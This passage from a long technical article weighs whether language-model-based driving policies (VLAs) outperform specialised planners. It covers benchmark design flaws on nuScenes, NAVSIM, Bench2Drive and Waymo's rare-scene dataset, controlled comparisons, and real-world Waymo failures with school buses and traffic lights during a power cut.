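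Hegde and colleagues compared two versions of DiMA, one in which the planner drives alone and one that keeps the language model. The planner alone fell furthest behind on the three-point turn, which was missing from its training data. It still did much better there than ordinary UniAD, so distillation passed on some, but not all, of what the language model could contribute. nuScenes has very few three-point turns, and one manoeuvre can't establish a general rule. Still, the result fits the main argument for keeping a language model in the car, which is that it can respond to an unusual event, such as a fire, as it happens.

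Developers can also use large models to fill gaps in the training scenes. Waymo has a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos. An engineer can type a request to add snow, change the time of day or create a whole scene, and the simulator produces matching camera images and lidar readings. Waymo has used it to simulate a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant. A teacher model can then be used to train a student model to drive in such scenes. However, engineers have to think of a situation before they can simulate it, and the simulated objects have to behave enough like real ones for the training to be useful.

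Automated critics help find gaps that nobody thought of. Waymo's Critic searches the fleet's drives for poor decisions, and Waymo generates better alternatives to use as training examples. Waymo says that without a good critic, its driving model would risk "grading its own homework". Some of that risk remains because the Critic comes from the same foundation model as the driving model. If the shared model has never learned that a certain kind of smoke means danger, the car may drive into it and the Critic may not flag the mistake.

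## What benchmark comparisons show

Researchers compare driving models mainly on three public benchmarks. Two, nuScenes and NAVSIM, use recordings of real driving, and the third, Bench2Drive, runs in the CARLA simulator. The entries are research models rather than the systems in Waymo's or Tesla's cars. They also tend to differ from one another in several ways at once, including their cameras and training data, so a high score for a model built on a language model doesn't show that the language model helped.

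### Why low errors on nuScenes were misleading

For several years, developers measured progress largely by the average error on nuScenes, the distance between the planned path and the recorded one over the next three seconds. In 2023, Zhai and others gave a small network the car's own speed and recent motion but no images, and it matched planners that used cameras. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and a later finding that camera-based planners barely got worse when researchers blanked out their cameras. *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the images also does little harm to newer VLAs with built-in world models.

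A car travelling at 12 metres a second on a straight road will usually be going about as fast three seconds later. A network given that speed can therefore predict positions 12, 24 and 36 metres ahead and be almost right without any view of the road. In a bend, the car's current rate of turning lets the network predict much of the path. Planners with cameras often receive the speed and turning rate too, and relying on them is an easy way to reduce the training error, as AutoE2E's developers found when their simulated car left the road. The few scenes in which a cyclist pulls out hardly affect the average error.

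A comparison can mislead if only one of the models receives data on the car's own motion. When Fu and colleagues re-ran two VLAs on nuScenes, the average error was 0.34 metres for OpenDriveVLA and 0.53 metres for UniDriveVLA. But their version of UniDriveVLA didn't receive this data, so the results are weak evidence of which design is better.

The shortcut works much less well when a car has to deal with the results of its own errors. On the *Bench2Drive* leaderboard, the blind network AD-MLP scores 18.05 out of 100, while UniAD, which uses cameras, scores 45.81. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) lists NAVSIM scores of 65.6 for a blind network, 83.8 for a camera-based planner and 94.5 for human drivers. NAVSIM can therefore distinguish a model with cameras from a blind one, but since a blind network gets about two thirds of the points, models with cameras mostly compete over the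 remaining 30 or so.

### How the PDM Score works

NAVSIM's main test has 12,146 moments from 136 recordings. At each one, the model plans the next four seconds, and the simulated drive along that plan receives a PDM Score, short for Predictive Driver Model Score. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *LWDrive*, write out the formula, which on a scale of 0 to 100 is

$$\mathrm{PDMS} = 100 \times \mathrm{NC} \times \mathrm{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\mathrm{EP} + 5\,\mathrm{TTC} + 2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}$$

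NC (no at-fault collision) drops to 0 if the car is at fault in a collision with another road user. DAC (drivable-area compliance) drops to 0 if any part of the car leaves the road surface. The fraction is a weighted average of progress (EP), safe time-to-collision (TTC) and comfort (C), each between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model proposes two plans for passing the cyclist on a narrow road. The first stays just inside the edge of the road, with 0.70 for progress and full marks for everything else:

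$$100 \times 1 \times 1 \times \frac{5(0.70) + 5(1) + 2(1)}{12} = 87.5$$

The second plan runs 40 centimetres further to the left and scores slightly higher on progress, at 0.72. The weighted average rises to 88.3, but one wheel crosses the edge, so DAC is 0, which makes the whole score 0.

Fu and colleagues show six plans that one model made for the same scene. Two scored about 87 and the other four scored 0, even though the best and worst plans were never more than 46 centimetres apart.

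A sharp penalty for crossing the edge of the road makes sense if there is a wall there. But NAVSIM scores a single plan that the model cannot revise, whereas a real car replaces its plan many times a second and could correct a small drift before it mattered. Much of the luck in whether a plan drifts over the edge evens out over 12,146 scenes, provided that nobody picks the lucky plans afterwards.

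### Ten VLAs and a language-free model under one protocol

Fu and colleagues at Wuhan University and the carmaker Great Wall Motor published the most careful comparison so far in November 2026. They compared ten families of vision-language-action (VLA) models with one language-free reference, a world-action model called DriveWAM. Each model kept its own network, cameras and other inputs. They scored all the models on a given benchmark with the same program, gave them the same degraded images, and allowed each only one trajectory per scene. When they ran the NAVSIM models' released weights, the scores came within 0.46 points of the published ones.

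Six of the ten families run on NAVSIM, and the other four on nuScenes, Bench2Drive or both. Fu and colleagues also built a VLA, DriveBase+, from an eight-billion-parameter VLM and a diffusion action head. The table gives PDM Scores for DriveBase+, DriveWAM and the best tested version of each of the six NAVSIM families.

| Model | Clear images | Blurred | Half brightness | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
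| DriveBase+ | 91.27 | 90.88 | 91.03 | 86.02 |
| ReCogDrive, 8 billion parameters | 90.91 | 89.24 | 90.40 | 85.09 |
| Qwen-Drive | 90.50 | 88.21 | 89.91 | 88.72 |
| WAM-Flow | 90.35 | 88.22 | 87.98 | 78.28 |
| DriveWAM (no language model) | 90.08 | 87.25 | 89.24 | not reported |
| AutoVLA | 89.48 | 84.20 | 80.41 | 56.87 |
| OneVL | 88.93 | 86.98 | 88.18 | 86.13 |
| NoRD | 85.80 | 83.77 | 84.10 | 79.99 |

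On clear images, the best VLA leads DriveWAM by 1.19 points, but DriveWAM beats three of the VLA families. There is good reason to doubt that language explains this narrow lead, because several of the leading VLAs had a final stage of reinforcement learning with a reward based on the PDM Score itself. In the two-billion-parameter ReCogDrive, this stage raised the score by 4.35 points, from 86.36 to 90.71, which is far more than the best VLA's lead over DriveWAM.

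A second version of the benchmark, NAVSIM v2, adds criteria that the PDM Score leaves out, including whether successive plans agree with one another. A car whose plans keep changing gives its passengers a jerky ride. Reinforcement learning reduced ReCogDrive's score on this criterion from 86.18 to 27.50. The kind of model that comes first also depends on which version of the overall score is used. Under the v2 score for the same scenes, DriveWAM leads with 90.33, the best VLA in the comparison, OneVL, has 88.85, and DriveBase+ falls to 81.24.

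DriveWAM is also an imperfect stand-in for a model trained only to drive. Its paper's title includes the phrase "video generative priors", which suggests that it builds on a network pretrained to generate video. If so, its result is evidence that a driving model doesn't need language, but not that it doesn't need broad pretraining.

**Choosing the best of several plans.** Some developers have a model produce several plans for one scene, score each against the recorded future, and report only the best score. A car can't do this on the road because it doesn't know the future. Fu and colleagues found that taking the best of six plans added 0.90 to 1.34 points to the scores of several planners. Only 0.83 points separated the five best earlier models, so a developer could use this method to move from fifth place to first without improving the model.

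Much of the gain comes from the abrupt drops in the PDM Score. In one trained version of DriveBase+, 42 per cent of it came from about 1 per cent of the scenes, in which the best and worst plans were within a metre of each other but their scores differed by at least 50 points. NVIDIA's figures for Alpamayo-R1, which are in metres, also use the best of six trajectories. They are useful for comparing NVIDIA's models with each other, but they overstate how close the car's actual path would be.

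**Degraded images.** The order of the models changes when the images get worse. In simulated snow, AutoVLA falls from sixth to last among 11 models and OneVL rises from seventh to second. Fu and colleagues summarise such changes with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Eleven models form 55 pairs. Snow reversed the order of 17 of these and left 38 as they were, so

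$$\tau = \frac{38 - 17}{55} = 0.38$$

Dimming changed the order much less, with a τ of 0.82. Blur gave 0.78.

These differences don't separate the VLAs from the language-free model. Averaged over five kinds of image damage, including blur, dimming and heavy compression, DriveWAM scored 88.86, close to the smaller ReCogDrive's 88.76 and well above AutoVLA's 83.92. Training on damaged images, which any developer could do with or without a language model, had a clearer effect. When Fu and colleagues included blurred and dimmed images in a planner's training, its average loss from those two kinds of damage fell from 2.20 points to 0.38, and its score on clear images stayed the same. The benefit carried over to motion blur but hardly at all to compression or noise.

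**The action head and the size of the VLM.** Fu and colleagues also changed one part of a model at a time. They started with a two-billion-parameter VLM, kept its weights fixed, and trained a diffusion action head by imitation. This version scored 86.83. The table shows the results of training a different head on the same VLM features.

| Action head | Change on clear images | Extra loss when images were blurred |
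|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Direct regression, which computes one path in a single step | −5.9 | 7.7 |
| Choice from a fixed vocabulary of actions | −13.5 | 23.3 |

After reinforcement learning, the system with an eight-billion-parameter VLM scored 0.17 points lower on clear images than the one with a two-billion-parameter VLM. Blur reduced the larger system's score by 1.89 points less, but the researchers had also changed the action head's starting weights, so size may not be the only reason.

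The experiment shows that a part of the model unrelated to language can change the score by more than the whole range in the first table. A developer who attached a poor action head to a good language model could therefore easily conclude that language models can't plan, and could make the opposite mistake if a language-free competitor had the poor head. The experiment doesn't show that a fixed vocabulary is always bad, since AutoVLA and NoRD choose from action tokens and score 89.48 and 85.80.

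### Planners that the study leaves out

Fu and colleagues leave out planners that generate many candidate paths and use a trained network to choose one. Choosing this way is legitimate because the network uses only what the car can see, unlike methods that choose a path using the known answer. These planners have the highest scores. *ChainFlow-VLA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists 93.5 for DriveSuprim and 93.1 for DrivoR, neither of which uses a language model. The paper's own planner proposes paths with a driving network, corrects them using features from a vision-language model, and picks the best. It scored 93.6 when trained on the standard data.

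Training on a larger share of the NAVSIM recordings raised ChainFlow-VLA's score by 1.2 points to 94.8, and DrivoR's score to 93.7. On the standard data, ChainFlow-VLA led DriveSuprim by only 0.1 points. In *SimScale*, adding simulated scenes to the training data raised the scores of various planners by up to 2.9 points.

ChainFlow-VLA describes its result as human-level because human drivers also score 94.8. However, the model scored lower than the human drivers on safety and made up the difference with more progress (91.9 against 87.5). The human drivers scored 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, for staying on the road and for keeping a safe time-to-collision, while the model scored 99.2, 99.0 and 97.2.

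### Closed-loop results on Bench2Drive

In Bench2Drive, the model drives a simulated car along 220 routes, each about 150 metres long and built around one of 44 kinds of difficult situation, such as a blocked lane or a sudden need to brake. Other traffic can respond to the car, unlike in NAVSIM.

The main measure is the driving score. For *N* routes, let *R*ᵢ be the share of route *i* that the car completes, and let each *p*ᵢⱼ be a penalty factor below 1 for an infraction on that route, such as a collision or a missed red light. Then

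$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i \prod_j p_{ij}$$

The success rate is the percentage of routes that the car completes without any infractions, so it is a better measure than the driving score of how often something goes wrong. Suppose a car completes ten routes but hits a cyclist on one, and the penalty factor for the collision is 0.5 (an invented figure). Its driving score is 95 and its success rate is 90 per cent.

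*BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds on SimLingo, a VLA released in 2025. It adds a small network that determines, for each frame, whether the model should write text before it acts. BLUE had the highest scores of the 27 methods listed in the paper. The strongest language-free model is TFv6, which Nguyen and colleagues present in *LEAD*. Neither paper lists the other's model.

| Model | Language model | Sensors | Expert it learned from | Driving score | Success rate, % |
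|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | no | six cameras | Think2Drive | 45.8 | 16.4 |
| HiP-AD | no | six cameras | Think2Drive | 86.8 | 69.1 |
| TransFuser++ | no | one camera, lidar | PDM-Lite | 84.2 | 67.3 |
| SimLingo | yes | one camera | PDM-Lite | 85.1 | 67.3 |
| BLUE | yes | one camera | PDM-Lite | 90.6 | 76.2 |
| TFv6, cameras only | no | cameras all round | LEAD | 91.6 | 79.5 |
| TFv6, best version | no | wide camera view, lidar, radar | LEAD | 95.2 | 86.8 |

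TFv6 leads by 4.6 points in driving score and 10.6 points in success rate. It still fails on about one route in eight, or roughly once every 1.1 kilometres of deliberately difficult driving.

**Sensors.** Much of TFv6's lead over BLUE depends on lidar and radar. The camera-only version of TFv6 is only 1.0 point ahead in driving score and 3.3 points ahead in success rate. Its cameras still cover every direction, an advantage over BLUE's single forward-facing camera. The camera-only version also has a smaller image network than the best version of TFv6, which accounts for some of the difference between those two versions.

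These models learn from programs, called experts, that drive in the simulator, because collecting human driving there is expensive. PDM-Lite follows hand-written rules, and Think2Drive learned by reinforcement learning. Both can read the exact position of every object from the simulator, so they drive well, but their driving is sometimes a poor example to learn from. If PDM-Lite brakes for a cyclist hidden behind a van, the model trains on a recording in which the car brakes for no visible reason.

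Nguyen and colleagues changed PDM-Lite so that it ignores road users outside the model's view, slows down in darkness or heavy rain, and leaves more room when turning across traffic. The new expert, also called LEAD, drives about as well as the old one. But when they trained TransFuser++ on the new expert's driving, with the same network and amount of data, its score rose by 1.4 points on Bench2Drive and from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2, a CARLA test with routes of about two kilometres.

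Think2Drive poses a different problem because it gives models that copy it less consistent examples of when to brake than PDM-Lite does. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) ran both experts three times through the same sudden-braking scenario. PDM-Lite drove at the same speeds each time, while Think2Drive's speeds varied with an average standard deviation of 3 metres a second.

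SimLingo and TransFuser++ learned from the same expert, PDM-Lite, and each succeeded on 67.3 per cent of the routes. TransFuser++ also had lidar and detailed labels of objects and road markings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the difference between the two approaches. But there is no sign here of a large advantage for either one when the expert is the same.

Ling and colleagues provide a better-controlled test of whether writing text before each action improves driving. They ran SimLingo over the routes many times, with and without the text. The text improved the driving on 14.5 per cent of the routes, made it worse on 23.6 per cent, and had no clear effect on the rest. BLUE performs better by writing text only when it is likely to help. SimLingo had the same pretrained weights with and without the text, so the experiment doesn't test whether those weights are useful.

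A model can do well on 150-metre routes and still be unable to drive two kilometres without repeated infractions. HiP-AD scores slightly higher than SimLingo on the short routes of Bench2Drive, but on the longer routes of Longest6 v2 it scores only 7, compared with 22 for SimLingo, 36 for BLUE and 62 for the best version of TFv6.

### When the test software does the steering

*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Bench2Drive's default software for turning a model's path into steering often ignores the path and heads for the next point on the route. In some scenarios it did so in more than half of all frames. If a model plans to swerve round a parked van, this software may steer the car straight on.

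When the test software's steering feature was switched off on a ten-route subset of the benchmark, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while that of VAD, a similar language-free planner, hardly changed (52.37 and 52.49). A program that used no sensors and drove towards each route point at 5 metres a second scored 48.57. UniAD had therefore scored slightly higher than this program largely because the test software was steering for it.

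The researchers conclude that scores obtained with the default software aren't comparable across models. They didn't test SimLingo, BLUE or TFv6, so it's unclear whether the problem affects the highest-scoring models. Bench2Drive's comfort measure has a worse fault. Across eight models, it correlated almost perfectly (0.97) with how long the car stood still.

### What a fair test would hold constant

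To find out whether language pretraining improves driving, researchers would train the same network from three sets of starting weights: those of a web-trained VLM, those of a network pretrained on images or video without text, and random weights. Everything else would stay the same, including the sensors, driving data, expert, route information, action head and any reinforcement learning. At test time, each version would produce one plan per scene and use the same steering software. A separate experiment would test whether having the model write text affects its driving.

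Waymo came closest to a controlled comparison when it trained EMMA on nuScenes with and without Gemini's weights, but the dataset was small and the test was open-loop. Bench2Drive was supposed to make such comparisons easier. According to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), it comes with official training data of 2 million labelled frames from 10,000 short clips, but BLUE and TFv6 both learned from other experts' driving. A useful next step would be to train SimLingo on LEAD's recordings, or TFv6 on PDM-Lite's with a single camera.

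Models can be fairly compared at equal chip budget and reaction time as well as at equal size. Carmakers have limits on both, and a small network without language leaves more computing power and time for lidar processing or a larger action head. The specialised model could therefore do better in this comparison even if language pretraining helps at equal size, so researchers should report both comparisons.

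The towns and kinds of situation in Bench2Drive's routes also appear in the training data, so web knowledge has little to add. A fair test of the main argument for language models needs rare situations and, ideally, real cars. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) used a real car but tested no specialised driving model. Four general-purpose models drove a Toyota Corolla slowly round a cone course, and only GPT-6 Astra finished.

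### Is architecture the real bottleneck?

Jia Xiaosong of Fudan University helped create Bench2Drive and Think2Drive. In an October 2026 interview with Leiphone, *复旦贾萧松：VLA、WAM新架构层出不穷，但真正的瓶颈不在模型架构*, he says that the limit on driving performance comes from imitation learning rather than from the network architecture that developers are arguing about. He reached this view in 2022, when his group trained larger models on what he considered practically unlimited data from an early, fairly simple version of the CARLA tests, and the cars kept making mistakes.

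Jia attributes this to imitation, which rewards a model for resembling the recorded driver rather than for driving well. His models never fully learned to obey traffic lights, for instance, because "move when the car in front moves" was correct in nearly all the recordings. If some drivers pass a cyclist and others wait behind her, a model trained to minimise its average error may choose something in between, which could be worse than either. Jia therefore favours the usual two stages, imitation and then reinforcement learning, but admits that nobody yet knows how to use the latter to improve hundreds or thousands of driving skills at once.

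Several benchmark results support him. Reinforcement learning raised ReCogDrive's score on NAVSIM by more than four points with the VLM unchanged. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues attached a new planning head to UniAD and VAD that still copies the expert's path but scores possible speeds by whether they are safe. The two models' driving scores on Bench2Drive rose by 28.5 and 32.7 points, respectively. The experiment changed both the head and what it learned from, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed, but neither involved language.

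TFv6 is evidence against the strong version of his claim. It learned entirely by imitation and came within two points of its expert's driving score, although its success rate was about ten points lower. Some failures blamed on imitation may have come from experts that were hard to copy. Architecture also affected some results. Nguyen and colleagues gained 2.3 points on Bench2Drive just by removing a small component that had made the car rely too heavily on the next route point, and Fu and colleagues scored 13.5 points lower on NAVSIM with the wrong action head. Reinforcement learning improves only what the reward measures, and ReCogDrive's plans became less consistent from one moment to the next because its reward did not penalise inconsistency.

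## Handling rare and unfamiliar situations

Suppose again that there are 1,000 kinds of rare event, from a burning van to a loose horse, but that the developer has a log of 200 million miles, roughly Waymo's driverless total by August 2026. If a car meets each kind once in 100 million miles (an invented figure), one of them turns up every 100,000 miles, yet the log holds only about two examples of each kind. If the events happen independently, the chance that the log has no example of a particular kind is

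$$P(0) = e^{-2} \approx 0.135$$

so about 135 of the 1,000 kinds don't appear at all. To collect an average of 100 examples of each, a fleet would have to drive 10 billion miles.

A network therefore has to generalise, but it may not need language to do so. A ladder, a mattress and a barbecue grill count as different kinds of event, but each is a solid object in the lane, and a driver should avoid all three in much the same way. If the 1,000 kinds fall into 20 groups like this, the log has about 100 examples of each group, and a specialised network might learn from those. Pretraining on images or practice in simulation could help too. The case for language pretraining is therefore strongest in situations like the fire and the rolling ball, where the driver has to work out what the event implies.

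### Waymo's collection of rare scenes

Waymo built its public dataset of rare scenes from 6.4 million miles of recorded driving. It used hand-written rules and a multimodal language model to select 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of what they were shown. *WOD-E2E* sorts the resulting 4,021 clips into 11 groups, such as construction, cyclists and debris. For the most relevant group here, Spotlight, Waymo used Gemini to search for unusual objects and then chose difficult cases by hand.

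A model plans five seconds of driving from camera images, the car's past motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. Human raters have already scored three possible paths for the same moment. Each path starts with 10 points and loses two for a problem with safety, the law or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A model's plan earns the score *s* of a rated path if it stays close enough to it. Outside that zone its score falls quickly:

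$$s \times 0.1^{\,\max\left(\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\, \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right) - 1,\; 0\right)}$$

The Δ terms are the distances between the two paths, along the road and across it, and the τ terms are the distances allowed. At 12 metres a second, the allowance after five seconds is 7.2 metres along the road and 1.8 metres across it. Suppose a plan for passing the cyclist follows a path rated 9 and is within the allowed distances after three seconds, but is 2.16 metres to one side of the path after five. It scores 9 at three seconds and 5.7 at five, an average of 7.3, and the minimum score for any plan is 4.

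Unlike the distance from a single recorded drive, this rater feedback score can give credit for several good responses to a scene. But it is still an open-loop measure, and a safe plan that resembles none of the three rated paths gets a 4. The scenes are also less unusual than "rare" suggests. In a newer collection of 20,000 clips, *nuReasoning* (2026), 81.3 per cent have a rarity score of only 5 or 6 out of 10, 0.4 per cent score 9 or 10, and a large share show roadworks.

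### Poutine and the results since

Poutine, which came first in Waymo's 2025 challenge, is a three-billion-parameter VLA built on Qwen2.5-VL. In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) trained it on 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's rare scenes. A much larger Qwen model wrote captions that named the important objects and explained the human driver's path. The developers then trained the model further with reinforcement learning on fewer than 500 scenes, using the rater feedback score as the reward.

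They also tested several versions without the reinforcement learning, on scenes whose ratings Waymo has published.

| Version | Rater feedback score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, no driving training | 5.59 |
| Trained on Japanese driving only | 7.74 |
| Trained without captions | 7.94 |
| Trained on Waymo's scenes only | 7.95 |
| Full training | 8.12 |
| Full training, with written reasoning before each plan | 8.08 |
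| Human drivers | 8.13 |

The general model's web knowledge helped little without training on driving. The captions added 0.18 points, about as much as the Japanese driving did, so language helped during training. Having the model write out its reasoning at test time did not help. But all the versions started from Qwen's web-trained weights, so the experiment can't isolate what those weights contributed.

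Early results from models without language were mixed. Swin-Trajectory, a lightweight network, scored 7.54 on the challenge's hidden test scenes, slightly more than Waymo's own baseline, a version of Gemini Flash fine-tuned on the dataset. That baseline was weak because it combined eight camera views into one small image. Poutine then scored 7.99, higher than both.

Language-free models have since caught up. *RAP* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) and *NTR* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) both use image networks pretrained without text. Their main competitors are VLAs. The model in *DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) writes a brief decision, such as to slow down and go straight, before it plans the path. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) added a small controller to NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 and reached the highest published score in October 2026. The table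 gives results on the hidden test scenes.

| Model | Language model | All scenes | Spotlight scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 with controller | yes | 8.135 | – |
| DriveMA, 4 billion parameters | yes | 8.079 | 7.169 |
| DriveMA, 2 billion parameters | yes | 8.060 | 7.251 |
| NTR, two networks combined | no | 8.046 | – |
| RAP | no | 8.043 | 7.204 |
| NTR, one network | no | 7.998 | – |
| Poutine | yes | 7.986 | 6.893 |
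| NoRD | yes | 7.709 | 6.531 |

The best VLA leads the best language-free entry by 0.09 points. Two copies of NTR that differed only in their random seed were 0.05 points apart, so the order of the entries just below the top means very little. On the Spotlight scenes, where knowledge of strange objects ought to matter most, RAP scores between the two versions of DriveMA and well above Poutine.

Zheng and colleagues also trained DriveMA to plan directly, without writing a decision first. Adding the written decision raised its overall score from 7.74 to 7.80 but lowered its Spotlight score from 7.09 to 6.83. Training on 240,000 questions and answers about driving then raised the Spotlight score to 7.19. Reinforcement learning raised the overall score from 7.89 to 8.06, a bigger gain than either of the other steps produced.

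These results make it hard to argue that a driving network needs language pretraining to plan well in rare scenes. But the test favours the specialised models, because all the entrants could train on 2,037 clips from the same 11 groups. A scene with debris in the road, though rare in traffic, was therefore familiar to the network. The dataset can't show how RAP would respond to a scene unlike any in its training clips.

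### SteerVLA in closed loop

*SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford, Berkeley and Microsoft, tests whether a language model can help a car through unusual situations when the car's actions affect what happens next. It uses two networks, each built on a vision-language model with about a billion parameters. The first describes the other road users and writes an instruction. The second uses the instruction and the camera image to plan the path.

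The instructions are more detailed than "turn left". To produce training examples, the developers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite an existing label and three seconds of data on the car's speed and heading, and asked for a more precise description. "The car is continuing straight" might become "The car accelerates normally, then drifts slightly right". The second network learns how wording corresponds to movement, so the first can specify a cautious lane change or a brisk one.

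SteerVLA scored 90.7 on Bench2Drive, compared with 85.9 for SimLingo, the VLA it builds on. SteerVLA's developers also picked out 80 routes with 11 kinds of unusual situation, and on those routes its lead grew from 4.8 points to 8.0. The table shows some of the results.

| Situation | Routes | SimLingo | SteerVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 10 | 62.7 | 96.5 |
| Traffic accident | 10 | 68.9 | 86.3 |
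| Blocked junction | 5 | 76.9 | 100.0 |
| Emergency vehicle | 5 | 70.0 | 76.0 |
| Cyclist at the roadside | 10 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| Pedestrian crossing unexpectedly | 10 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| All 11 situations | 80 | 83.9 | 91.9 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the first three rows, where something blocks the way and the car has to decide whether to wait or go round. Written instructions seem to help with that decision. They made no difference with the cyclist, and the score with the unexpected pedestrian was slightly lower, perhaps because those situations mostly require braking promptly or judging a gap well.

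SteerVLA and SimLingo both contain a language model, so comparing them tests two ways of using language. All the models in NVIDIA's tests of Alpamayo-R1 on difficult scenes also contained one. SteerVLA also has an extra network, and this two-network design scored 88.8 on the full benchmark when trained with SimLingo's original labels, so the detailed labels and reasoning accounted for less than half of SteerVLA's gain. TFv6, which uses lidar and radar but no language model, still scores higher on that benchmark.

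SteerVLA takes 2.51 seconds to respond on a data-centre processor. The simulator pauses during that time, but a real car travelling at 12 metres a second would cover 30 metres. Gao and colleagues haven't yet tried to speed up SteerVLA. They also report that the car recovers poorly after a bad lane change. This is the usual weakness of imitation learning, and the VLM's general knowledge evidently didn't fix it.

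### What general models know about driving

Language models might contribute more if developers knew which parts of the models' knowledge to rely on. VLADBench, a benchmark from Huawei and the University of Science and Technology of China, divides driving into 29 tasks with 12,000 questions. *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Tian and colleagues) tested 20 models on it. The table gives results for the two with the highest overall scores.

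| Skill | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Right of way | 79.0 | 80.6 |
| Signs, lights and road markings | 69.1 | 70.8 |
| Which sign or light applies to which lane | 49.6 | 47.9 |
| What another road user intends to do | 47.8 | 54.3 |
| Choosing the next manoeuvre | 48.0 | 47.9 |
| Overall | 58.9 | 61.0 |

The models do best on questions about written rules and worst on applying those rules to a particular street. A model may correctly state that a red arrow means stop but fail to identify which lane the arrow controls. The lower scores also overstate the models' ability, because on most tasks a model gets 20 points just for answering in the right format. A model that guessed among four options would average 40.

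Training on driving questions helps, but it can damage other skills. DriveLM, a driving version of a four-billion-parameter model, scored 55.0 on signs and signals, up from the original model's 49.0, but its score on relations between lanes fell from 45.7 to 21.2. Training the original model on a broad mixture of driving and general questions raised its overall score from 46.2 to 59.5, about level with GPT-4o. The study also found that a better vision encoder may help more than a larger language model.

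These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would score higher. But Qwen3.5-4B still showed the gap between knowledge and decisions in 2026, before it was trained on driving explanations.

### Failures on public roads

Driverless cars have failed in unusual situations in at least three ways. The software may fail to interpret the scene correctly. It may interpret the scene correctly but follow a bad policy for what to do in such cases. Or an engineering fault, such as a delay or a bug, may stop the car from acting on a correct interpretation and a sound policy. Broader general knowledge would help mainly with the first kind of failure.

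**Stopped school buses.** In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving round a stopped school bus. Waymo told the regulator that it finished updating the software on 17 November, and it filed a recall in December. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, cases also occurred in Austin, and Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

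The update evidently didn't end the problem. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Outsiders can't tell how much the update helped because they don't have the total number of incidents or the number of stopped buses the cars met before and after it.

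It isn't yet clear from the official record which kind of failure this was. Waymo's recall was for a "software issue", which could mean any of the three, and NHTSA is still investigating the cause of the later incidents. A shortage of examples seems unlikely, because school buses stop on American streets every school day. A lack of information about the rule also seems unlikely, because the rule is common in web text and simple enough to program by hand. Nobody outside Waymo knows what the system's VLM did in these incidents.

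**Dark traffic lights.** On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets and added to the congestion. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop and had passed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff that it was safe to go, and so many requests came in at once that some cars had to wait. By Waymo's account, which is not a regulator's finding, the cars interpreted the lights correctly, and the trouble came from the policy of requesting confirmation and a support system that couldn't handle the demand.

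The blackout also shows a weakness in the opening arithmetic, which assumes that rare events happen to each car independently. A power cut, flood or earthquake can put hundreds of cars in the same unfamiliar situation within minutes. A fallback that works well for one car, such as calling a human, may fail when the whole fleet needs it.

### Simulation, caution and confident mistakes

Developers of specialised models can simulate many of the examples their recordings lack. A simulator can turn two recordings of a loose horse into thousands of variations, with the horse nearer, faster or partly hidden. Waymo says it uses closed-loop simulation to find and test some of the rarest events before its cars encounter them on the road.

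RAP shows that such training scenes needn't look real. Feng and colleagues argue that driving depends more on shapes and movements than on textures and lighting, so they draw roads as simple outlines and vehicles as coloured boxes. They had 1,200 hours of labelled driving but camera images for only about 120 of them, and the drawings let them use the rest. They also moved the car off its recorded path so the network could practise returning to it, and redrew scenes from the positions of other vehicles. In all, they produced more than 500,000 artificial examples. They also trained the network so that the features it extracts from real images resemble those it extracts from drawings.

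None of these drawings adds a new kind of event, yet RAP is among the best models on Waymo's rare scenes. A good score there may depend less on knowing about strange objects than on steering round things and recovering from mistakes. That supports the case for specialised models, but it doesn't help with the 135 kinds of event missing from the imaginary log. Somebody still has to think of those events first, though a language model could suggest some.

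Another reply is that a car doesn't need to understand everything it meets. If it detects a large unknown object, it can slow down and stop without identifying it. That is often enough at low speed with nobody close behind. Stopping is a poor response on a freeway, in front of a fire engine or on a railway crossing, and self-driving cars became a nuisance in San Francisco because they stopped. A car also has to recognise that something is wrong before it can be cautious, and it may not register a burning van as an obstacle if the lane beside the van is clear.

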